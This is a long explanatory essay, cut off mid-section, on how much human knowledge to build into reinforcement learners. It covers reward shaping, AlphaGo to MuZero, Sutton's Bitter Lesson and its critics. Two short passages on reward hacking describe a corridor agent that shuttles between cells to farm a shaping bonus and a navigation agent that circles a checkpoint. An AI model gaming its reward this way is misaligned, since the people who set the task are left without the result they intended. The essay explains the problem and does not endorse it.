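# Human knowledge versus learning from scratch in reinforcement learning

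## Rewards, and the places where human knowledge enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a rule chosen by its designers scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board and video games, controllers for walking robots and, more recently, large language models.

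People in the field disagree about how much to tell the learner. A common view is that the reward should reflect only the final aim, such as winning a game, and that the learner should work out everything else. But engineers often add rewards for progress along the way or begin training with recordings of people doing the task. Both approaches have had famous successes. Part of the disagreement comes from two different claims that sound alike, so the terms need clear definitions.

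### The loop, in a corridor

As an example, a learner moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. It starts in cell 0, and the goal is cell 5. It can step left or right, but a step left from cell 0 hits the wall and leaves it there.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes the interaction between a learner and its environment as a cycle. The learner observes the state, which here is the number of its cell. It then chooses an action using its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An untrained learner might step left or right with probability one half each. The environment moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, a single number set by the reward function. The cycle repeats until the learner reaches the goal or runs out of time.

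The learner's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for stepping into cell 5 and 0 for everything else. This is a sparse reward, since it comes only with the final outcome. With γ = 0.9, a learner that walks straight to the goal gets the reward on the fifth step, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A learner that takes one step back along the way arrives on the seventh step, for a return of about 0.53. With γ = 1 both walks have a return of 1, so only discounting makes the shorter walk better.

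A sparse reward slows learning for two reasons. The first is that the learner must initially reach the goal by luck. Stepping at random, it needs 30 steps on average in this corridor and 2,550 in one ten times as long, which is tolerable. But if every step to the left returns the learner to the start, the average rises to 62 steps in the short corridor and about 2.3 quadrillion in the long one.

After the first success, the news has to travel backwards. Many methods keep an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from each state s, and after each step they correct it:

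V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next state and α sets the size of the correction. Take α = 1, start every estimate at zero, and let the learner walk straight to the goal each time. The first run changes only the estimate for cell 4, which becomes 1. The second run raises cell 3 to 0.9. Cell 0 stays at zero until the fifth run.

A dense reward gives the learner feedback at many steps. The designer might keep the reward of 1 for reaching the goal and add 0.1 for every step to the right. Adding terms like this to guide learning is called reward shaping. It is appealing because the learner now gets feedback from its first step to the right.

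The bonus also carries a risk that depends on γ. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal has a return of about 1.07, while shuttling right and left between two cells forever has a return of about 0.53, so the bonus does no harm. With γ = 0.99, the straight walk has a return of about 1.45 and the shuttling about 5.03, so the best policy never reaches the goal. This is usually called reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that the designer did not intend.

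"Sparse" and "dense" are matters of degree. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define reward density as the share of all possible transitions whose reward exceeds the base level, usually zero. The corridor has ten possible moves from its five non-goal cells. The sparse rule rewards one of them and the dense rule rewards five, so the densities are 10% and 50%.

Molinghen and Lenaerts show that reward density can be a misleading measure of how easy a task is. They took a small map with 101 transitions, three of which led to the goal, and disabled up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the density slightly, from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but an agent moving at random reached the goal less often. In another experiment, cooperating agents had to get past two laser beams, and the researchers added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam. They delayed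 this reward by zero to four steps, which left the density unchanged. The shorter the delay, the better the policy the agents learned. These are toy grids, but it seems to be true more generally that where the rewards fall matters as well as how many there are.

### Six ways in

The reward is only one of the places where people can put knowledge into a learner. Most of the real examples below come from two game-playing systems. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2.

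- The reward: the bonus of 0.1 for each step right encodes the designer's knowledge that the goal lies to the right.
- The starting policy, or human examples: AlphaGo Zero's predecessors first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and only then improved by reinforcement learning.
- The training environment and its curriculum (a planned order of tasks from easy to hard): the designer starts the learner in cell 4, next to the goal, and moves the start back one cell at a time.
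- The observations and actions on offer: OpenAI Five received the state of the game as arrays of data instead of screen pixels, and hand-written scripts chose the order in which it bought items.
- The design of the neural network, the adjustable function that computes the policy: AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the board as a 19-by-19 image, which matches the grid of the game.
- Search or rules from outside: AlphaGo Zero looks ahead by simulating moves, using a perfect copy of the rules that its programmers supplied.

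These routes have different consequences when the knowledge is wrong. The learner can, at least in principle, recover from a poor starting policy. If it begins by copying a person who dawdled in cell 3, enough trial and error under the sparse reward can remove the habit. But more training under a flawed reward only makes the learner better at shuttling.

Limits on observations or actions are different because they cap what any amount of training can achieve. Berner and colleagues thought their agent could ultimately have played better without its scripts, but they left the scripts in because the system reached superhuman level first. Human knowledge fairly often stays in a system for practical reasons like this, which have little to do with any theory of how machines should learn.

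### A simple reward is one claim, learning from scratch another

AlphaGo Zero had a very simple reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each game. Its network also started with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and learned by playing against itself, called self-play, with no human games to copy. People often treat having a simple reward and learning from scratch as the same thing because AlphaGo Zero, the most famous example, did both.

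Even here, the phrase "from scratch" needs qualifying. Silver and colleagues say that the program had no domain knowledge beyond the rules, but they also list what they built in. The program used the rules to simulate moves and to score finished games, with a scoring method suited to games that stop before the players have settled their territory. The network's input had the shape of the board, and the training exploited the fact that a Go position means the same thing after a rotation or a reflection.

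In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that a naive reader would think the programmers had needed no knowledge of Go. Marcus pointed out that they had built in the board structure, the rules, and the treatment of symmetry. Their choice of search techniques presumably drew on human knowledge too.

Both descriptions are accurate, and later systems gave up some items on the list. AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), dropped the use of symmetry because it also had to play chess and shogi, whose rules are not symmetric. It kept the rules and a board encoding based on them. MuZero, a later successor, learned a model of the rules during self-play and used that model to search (*Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021).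 People still designed the network and chose the game for each of these systems.

So requiring no human knowledge at all would rule out every system. Learning from scratch is more usefully defined as training from random initial parameters without human examples. It may still involve other human priors, meaning knowledge or preferences that people put in instead of leaving them to be learned. Some authors use the phrase more loosely. Berner and colleagues call their second training run a "from-scratch model" to distinguish it from their main run, which carried its parameters through more than twenty changes to the game and the code. The second run still used the team's detailed reward.

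With that meaning fixed, the two claims come apart, and all four combinations exist.

| | From scratch | With human examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reward | AlphaGo Zero: win or loss | DeepSeek-R1-Zero: automatic checks on the answer and its format, starting from a model of human text |
| Detailed reward | OpenAI Five: winning, plus terms for deaths, resources and other events | Robot controller trained on motion capture: points at each step for matching a recorded human movement |

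DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a name that recalls AlphaGo Zero, but it started with more human knowledge. Its developers skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, yet they applied reinforcement learning to a base model, a network already trained to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people.

The robot controller belongs on the right of the table, even though its network often starts from random parameters, which sounds like learning from scratch. The human examples enter through the reward, because the recording defines what earns points. Without the recording, the controller would have nothing to learn from.

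AlphaGo Zero's predecessors learned from human games but, like AlphaGo Zero, were rewarded only for winning, which puts them in the same cell of the table as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A contest between AlphaGo Zero and those predecessors is therefore evidence about human examples, and about the several other things that changed between versions, but provides almost none about whether a designer should add bonuses to a reward. Answering that question requires comparing systems in the same column.

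### What people disagree about

The shuttling learner is a small case of a known problem with shaping. Roitman describes a similar case, in which a navigation agent circles a single checkpoint for endless reward and never reaches its destination. Potential-based shaping is a partial remedy in theory. The designer gives every state a score, and each step adds the change in that score to the reward, so a step back loses roughly what the step forward gained. This leaves the best policies unchanged, but it does not guarantee that the scores help the agent learn.

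Even a safe bonus may become less useful as training goes on. Once the learner in the corridor has found the goal and its estimates have spread back to cell 0, the 0.1 per step no longer helps it learn. In large systems, though, detailed rewards may do more than save computation that a developer could supply instead. Berner and colleagues had a great deal of computation and still reported that the extra terms were important for successful training.

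A related worry is that a learner may never find a sparse reward. Go is an easy case because every finished game has a winner, so even two players moving at random produce a +1 and a −1 in their first game. A robot arm moving at random in front of a closed door may never open it. Whether such a learner needs human examples, a curriculum or just more time is an empirical question, though more time probably won't always be enough, judging by the 2.3 quadrillion steps of the unforgiving corridor.

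Another doubt concerns what the simple reward leaves out. Winning is the whole aim in Go, but a delivery robot in a real corridor should also avoid hurting people. If it knocks over a visitor on the way to its goal, it still collects its full reward of 1, even though nobody who wrote that rule would want this result.

Adding the rest of what people want to the reward helps only if people are good at writing it down. The OpenAI Five team constructed its reward function once, at the start of the project, based on members' familiarity with the game, and found that it worked fairly well with minor tweaks. The corridor bonus looked just as sensible, but it failed when the discount factor was raised from 0.9 to 0.99.

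## The case for simple rewards and learned behaviour

The corridor bonus failed because its designer overlooked the discount factor. But according to the best-known argument for leaving human knowledge out of learning systems, even correct knowledge that helps a system at first can hold it back years later.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. It has four steps:

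1. Researchers build what they know about a problem into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying work.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of further gains.
4. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, search and learning, which keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton's argument depends on the falling price of computation. He says researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computers, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to get better results. But soon after a typical project ends, the same money buys far more computation.

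The argument depends on the claim that hand-built systems level off, because cheaper computation alone would not let plain learners overtake them. Suppose that expert knowledge makes a program as good as a plain learner with 100 times the computation, and that affordable computation doubles every two years. The plain learner reaches the expert program's original level in a little over 13 years. By then the expert program can run on the faster machines too, and if it uses them equally well, its advantage is still equivalent to 100 times the computation.

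Sutton gives some reasons to expect this. Researchers who add knowledge have less time to work on scaling, and they grow attached to their approach. Hand-built parts also complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He treats these as tendencies and accepts that adding knowledge and scaling need not conflict.

The evidence comes from the history of AI. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks with far less built-in knowledge replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, although it also judged positions by features that human experts had designed.

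None of these cases is about rewards. Applying the lesson to reinforcement learning requires the further assumption that a shaping bonus, like other built-in knowledge, will help early and obstruct later. That is plausible, but the history of speech recognition can't establish it.

It also helps to separate the history from the advice people draw from it. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a "soft" reading of the lesson, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. Sutton's own advice is somewhere in between. He wants researchers to stop building in ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and to build in only general methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

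Critics dispute this history, but even someone who accepts all of it could reject the advice for a particular project. The advice assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper and that a learner can turn it into experience. Turning computation into experience is easy in Go, where a computer can play millions of games against itself, and much harder for a robot that has to make each attempt in real time. The advice also assumes that the developer can wait. An engineer may need a working product next year, and Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term.

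### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go is the strongest evidence for this view because people had tried so hard to write Go knowledge into programs by hand. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes Go as so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it. Programs had to learn from records of games or from self-play. Over about four years, DeepMind built a series of programs that used less and less human knowledge.

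*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the original AlphaGo, which used human games heavily. One network learned to predict the human player's move from 30 million positions from an online Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then trained by playing earlier versions of itself, with the same win-or-loss reward that AlphaGo Zero later used, and beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Another network learned from self-play to estimate who would win from a given position. The finished program combined its networks with a search through possible continuations.

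AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. The finished program still benefited from human games, because the network trained to copy them worked better in its search than the stronger network trained to win. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had narrowed the other network's choices to a single best move.

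AlphaGo Zero did without the human games. Its one network looks at the board and produces a probability for each move, written p, and a forecast of the result, written v. Before each move in a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows moves that have done well so far, or that the network favours and the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. The number of times the search visits each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

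(z − v)² − π · log p

where z is the final result, +1 or −1. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large parameters.) The first term trains the network to predict the winner. The second trains it to pick immediately the moves that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

This mechanism explains a good deal of how such a simple reward could work. The learner in the corridor gets no useful feedback until it first reaches the goal. AlphaGo Zero's reward gives it only one number per game, but the search also gives it a full set of target probabilities at every move. It therefore gets dense feedback despite the sparse reward, without anyone designing bonuses. However, the search needs an exact simulator of what each move leads to, which programmers can write quickly for Go but not for tasks in a kitchen.

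After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It beat that version 100–0 after 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result to suggest that systems using reinforcement learning can perform much better than those relying on human expertise.

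The 100–0 score exaggerates the effect of dropping human games, because the network had changed too. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same set of games, two changes to the architecture each raised the Elo rating by about 600 points. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent. It had the same type of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. The match can't separate the effects of the human games and the handcrafted features, but it is decent evidence that together they had stopped helping by then and were probably making the program weaker.

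The researchers also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture purely to copy human moves. It was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. On a set of professional games, the results after three days were:

| | Network trained on human games | AlphaGo Zero's network |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
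| Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network that had never seen a human game was worse at predicting professionals' moves than the human-trained network, but better at predicting which player would win. Imitating experts more accurately did not mean being better at the game. But the human-trained network only imitated and never learned from self-play, so this comparison is evidence against stopping at imitation. It provides little evidence about whether imitation is a bad place to start, which the match with AlphaGo Master tests more directly.

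AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, with almost the same settings for all three games. Silver and colleagues tested it in 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program with handcrafted rules for judging features such as pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi champion Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws. In Go it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40, although it no longer used the board's symmetry.

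AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its training games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many. This fits Sutton's account rather well, since an enormous amount of computation replaced decades of expert work on chess programs.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the next step, MuZero, which replaces the simulator used in search with a model it learns. One part of the network turns the board into a set of numbers, called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts good moves and the likely result. Training compares the network's predictions over five steps with what really happened and with what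 the search recommended. The hidden states don't have to correspond to real boards, as long as the predictions are accurate.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games, with a median score of 2,041% on a scale where 100% is human level. MuZero still had some outside help. The environment supplied the legal moves for the current position, though not for imagined ones. Schrittwieser and colleagues also gave the chess version the last 100 board positions as input, instead of the eight given to AlphaZero, so that it could predict draws correctly.

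On the board games, all of these programs learned only from the final result. Such a reward can therefore be enough, at least when a learner can play millions of games and search ahead, but the series does not show that it works better than a more detailed reward. In Atari, MuZero learned from the points each game awards during play, which are often a much denser reward.

### What the designer does not know

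Another argument for simple rewards is that designers can write bonuses only for behaviour they already know to be good. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board, and later played previously unknown variations more often than the known ones. A bonus for textbook joseki would have made it less likely to play the new variations. A bot for the video game Dota 2 also learned a skill that nobody had rewarded.

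The corridor shows how a bonus can steer an agent away from a shortcut that the designer didn't know about. Suppose the wall beside cell 0 conceals a door that leads straight to the goal. Under the sparse reward, with γ = 0.9, stepping left through the door has a return of 1 and walking right has a return of 0.66, so the best policy uses the door. With the bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right, the door's return is still 1 but the walk's rises to 1.07, so the best policy ignores the door. Halving the bonus would fix this by lowering the walk's return to 0.86, but a designer who doesn't know about the door has no reason to halve it.

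When Google DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, it argued that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Silver and colleagues added that even reliable human examples may limit the performance of a system that learns from them.

AlphaGo's record suggests that this ceiling applies mainly to pure imitation. It started from human games, many of them by amateurs, and went on to beat Lee Sedol. Once a system also learns from winning and losing, the more serious worry is bias, because a learner that starts with human habits may explore mostly near them and miss better strategies. AlphaGo Master's defeat is consistent with this, though its handcrafted features could also explain it.

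### From games to intelligence in general

The most ambitious version of the argument is *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. Silver had led the work on AlphaGo. The paper proposes that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. One of its examples is a squirrel whose only reward is for avoiding hunger. To do this well, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from finding them. Memory needs no separate reward because it already helps the squirrel avoid hunger.

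The hypothesis puts the complexity in the environment instead of the reward. AlphaGo Zero is a small example, since it learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward for winning. But the hypothesis does not specify how long learning would take, and it comes with no guarantee that a learner could succeed with a practical amount of experience. Somebody could therefore accept it and still add shaping terms to save time. The hypothesis also leaves open which reward would lead to behaviour that people want.

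Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). A scalar is a single number, and they objected that many decisions involve conflicting aims. To combine speed and safety in a single number, for example, the designer of the delivery robot in the corridor has to decide before training how many seconds of delay are worth one collision. If the owner later wants a more careful robot, the old reward no longer describes the task. Vamplew and colleagues prefer to give the learner a separate number for each aim, so that it can learn about all of them and adjust when priorities change.

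I think the reply refutes the idea that one number is always the best way to describe what people want. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that learners should discover behaviour for themselves, because a learner with separate rewards for speed and safety still has to work out how to move.

Silver and Sutton returned to the question of human data in their April 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. According to *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog essay that largely agrees with them, their central point is that a system trained only to reproduce human knowledge cannot reliably discover anything beyond it. Silver and Sutton propose agents that act in the world, observe the results and keep improving throughout their lifetimes. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* adds that such agents would adapt over months or years and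 use world models, which are simulations that predict the consequences of their actions.

Part of the appeal of learning from experience is the amount of data it can produce. AlphaGo learned from 30 million human positions. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in three days, or over 700 million positions at about 150 moves a game, and their quality rose as the program improved. It is much less clear whether experience outside games can grow like this, since a medical trial or a year of schooling can't be sped up in the same way.

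### The bets in 2026

Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Silver's stated aim, quoted in The Decoder, is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge."

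In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe a system that learns without pre-training or imitation in "a world built to teach it". Such a system would learn from scratch in the strict sense, but it would still rely on human priors, because somebody has to build the world and decide what it teaches.

Sutton restated his position in a lecture at MIT on 13 May 2026. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he wants to design an agent's mind that contains nothing specific to the world and learns everything from experience. The Tech points out that large language models fit the bitter lesson only in part, because they use massive computation but also depend on human knowledge in their training data. Sutton said only that it remains to be seen whether an opposing approach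 will replace them. He also predicted that future textbooks will recommend some built-in knowledge while emphasizing open-ended learning, which is a milder view than his reputation suggests.

The lecture set out a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The agent picks out features of its experience and sets itself a sub-problem for each one, such as making a toy repeat a sound. Solving the sub-problem gives it an option, which is a reusable way of behaving, and it learns to predict what each option leads to. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) adds that every part keeps learning and that each learned weight has its own step size, which the system also learns. OaK is in effect an answer to the problem of sparse rewards, because the agent invents its own intermediate goals instead of receiving them from a designer.

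Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed later founded Oak Lab in Toronto to build agents that learn this way. In the announcement, quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. So he evidently rejects the interpretation of his essay that scale is all you need. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. They also believe the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep learning after its release.

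No results yet show whether either bet will succeed. As of September 2026, the news from Ineffable was about funding and hiring. Sutton told the MIT audience that he could not show large-scale examples of OaK because it needs reliable continual learning, which researchers do not have yet. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning without losing old skills or the ability to learn new ones.

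## The case for building human knowledge in

Sutton's critics mostly accept that computation matters, but they doubt that the winning systems did without human knowledge. They also point out that people and animals learn quickly because they start with so much built-in knowledge.

### The human design inside successful systems

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson*. He argued that AI systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved to other parts of the work. His main example was the convolutional neural network, then the standard tool for labelling images. It applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, so a network that can recognise a cat on the left can also recognise one on the right. Engineers supplied that idea, and Brooks thought that making a network learn it would increase the training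 required by many orders of magnitude.

People also choose the rest of the architecture, design the training procedure and label the examples. Brooks mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no human driver would do, because drivers know that stop signs are red. Developers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting and recovers the true colour of objects, or collect and label enough photographs for the network to learn it. Brooks counts both as putting knowledge in. He wants researchers to compare the total cost of each approach, including labour and electricity.

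The convolution example is weaker now than it was in 2019. Vision transformers, a later type of network with much less of this structure built in, matched convolutional networks once researchers trained them on hundreds of millions of images. So a network can learn what Brooks thought engineers should supply, but it needs a huge number of images, which supports his point about total cost.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus makes a similar argument by comparing two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo Zero and an early Atari player. The Atari player had no built-in rules, symmetry tricks or tree search. It received only the screen, the score and the available joystick moves, so it was much closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero. Marcus assumed that it could not have reached the top level at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra structure.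 That is plausible, though he had no test results for the Atari system on Go.

Marcus also expected that a system that could play both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either program had. MuZero later played both with less built-in knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero. It kept tree search, as Marcus would have predicted, but Sutton also recommends search. The two disagree more clearly about knowledge of objects, space and causality, which Marcus would consider building in and Sutton would leave the system to learn.

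The chess program Stockfish combines human knowledge with learning. Some time after it lost to AlphaZero, its developers replaced its handwritten rules for judging positions with a small neural network but kept its carefully engineered search. According to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, a blog essay from August 2025, the network was hundreds of times smaller than the best one used by Leela, a program that had learned chess from only the rules. The new Stockfish beat Leela anyway. It had been the top program since 2020, was still unbeaten when the essay appeared, and could run on a phone.

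The essay treats Stockfish's win as a limit to the bitter lesson because Stockfish used the smaller model. However, its developers removed the part that contained human opinions about good chess positions and kept the human engineering that made the search fast. Stockfish is therefore good evidence for engineering that uses computation efficiently, but rather poor evidence for telling a learner how to judge positions.

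A reader commenting on Brooks's essay distinguished helpful from harmful knowledge by suggesting that good built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. Convolution comes close to this, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in an image, but a handwritten chess rule about pawn structure would rule out some strong moves. The commenter added that it is not at all obvious how to find good built-in knowledge.

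### What people bring to a new game

In *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (The Gradient, 2018), Andrey Kurenkov asks the reader to imagine never having played any game and then learning a board game from a friend who explains the legal moves but not the aim or the scoring. The imagined player finally wins after thousands of losses. Kurenkov argues that no person would choose to learn this way, so it is odd to make it the standard method for machines.

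Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. Players got no instructions, and the only reward came at the door. The researchers then redrew the game to hide familiar visual cues, without changing its layout, rules or shortest route. A separate group of 120 people played each version.

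| What the redrawn game hid | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object was | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces would hold or lift the player | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Where the objects were, among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped players, but less than their more general assumptions that anything that stood out was worth visiting and that things that looked alike would behave alike. The 20-minute figure may be too low, because the game had a 30-minute limit and many people gave up on that version.

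Dubey and colleagues trained a learning agent on smaller versions of the redrawn games to check that the games were not just harder to see. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were solid made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long when similar things looked different. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which is built to treat things that look alike in similar ways.

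The results also suggest that visual knowledge only partly explains why people learned faster than the agent. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions, or a minute of play, while the agent needed about 4 million. At that rate, the people who took 20 minutes with every cue hidden used roughly 60,000 actions, still far fewer than the agent, even though they were playing a harder game. They still had some knowledge that the redrawing didn't remove, such as that things fall and that games have goals. They may also have been better at learning than the agent.

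All of this is compatible with Sutton's view, because adults learned about keys and ladders from experience. The experiment shows that prior knowledge is valuable, but not that an engineer has to write it. Dubey and colleagues mention that an agent could instead turn its own past experience into reusable knowledge.

They also found a case where knowledge did harm. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. Rewards were hidden in the empty space around her, and an agent moving at random collected almost four times as much as the people did. The players' assumption led them away from the rewards, just as the bonus led the corridor learner away from the hidden door.

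Kurenkov argues that prior knowledge need not restrict a learner permanently, because the learner can start with it and then revise it. He expected that AlphaGo Zero could have started from human games and still reached the same level. That is a little less certain given that AlphaGo Master, which did start from human games, lost to AlphaGo Zero.

### What evolution wrote into brains

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied to Sutton in October 2025 with the example of a newborn zebra, which can run within minutes. He argued that it could never learn to run that soon from random muscle twitches, so evolution must have trained much of its brain in advance (TBPN Digest, *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant*, 2025). On this view, animals are not examples of learning from scratch.

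Evolution gave the zebra a good starting policy. Adam Marblestone, who works on both neuroscience and AI, thinks that evolution also shaped the reward. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, his essay in Asterisk, builds on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out a bit like an untrained neural network. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed from birth and supplies reflexes and rewards.

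Evolution favours animals that survive and reproduce, but a reward for having offspring would be so sparse that a young animal would probably die before learning anything from it. Marblestone argues that animals instead evolved many intermediate rewards, for things like food, warmth, play and company. *Reward is Enough* describes a squirrel that learns everything from the single aim of avoiding hunger, but in his account squirrels are interested in acorns from an early age. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, he compared these reward signals to computer code that generates a curriculum, with different signals turning on at different stages of development.

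Some biological evidence supports this. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the complicated instructions would be under Byrnes's theory. In young songbirds, certain dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song. Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated. The cell types are especially indirect evidence because the same regions control reflexes, and a complicated set of reflexes might also need many cell types.

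In the discussion under his post *We need a field of reward function design*, Byrnes says he thinks a quite simple reward would be enough to produce an AI far more capable than any human, and he denies that better reward functions explain what people can do and language models can't. But he expects that an AI with such a simple reward would not care whether people lived or died. He studies the brain's rewards because they sometimes lead to compassion, and he hopes to learn how to make an AI care about people.

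Another reply is that evolution works by trial and error, so the zebra's innate knowledge came from search. Marcus calls this one of the weakest objections he has heard. If evolution counts as learning, he says, then "learning" covers everything either side has ever proposed. He is right that the newborn has knowledge before it has any experience. But the origin of that knowledge matters to an engineer. Evolution found its rewards by testing them on enormous numbers of animals, which is a reason to search for good rewards but little reason to trust handwritten ones.

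### When the designer's own measure is the wrong reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a mathematical problem. Satinder Singh, the first author, later co-wrote *Reward is Enough*. The problem separates two things that most work on reinforcement learning treats as one: the designer's measure of success, F, and the reward, R, that the agent learns from. The optimal reward is

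R* = argmax over R of E[F(h)]

where h is the agent's whole history when it learns from R, and E is the average over the environments it might face. In principle, the designer gives the agent each possible reward in turn, lets it live a full life, and keeps the reward whose agent scores best on F. The designer's own measure is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can never do worse. The interesting question is whether it can do better.

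Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are in the same cell, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. The designer's score is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

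The researchers considered rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty part was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action repeated immediately earns 0, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9. They searched for the best weights and averaged the results over 200 runs.

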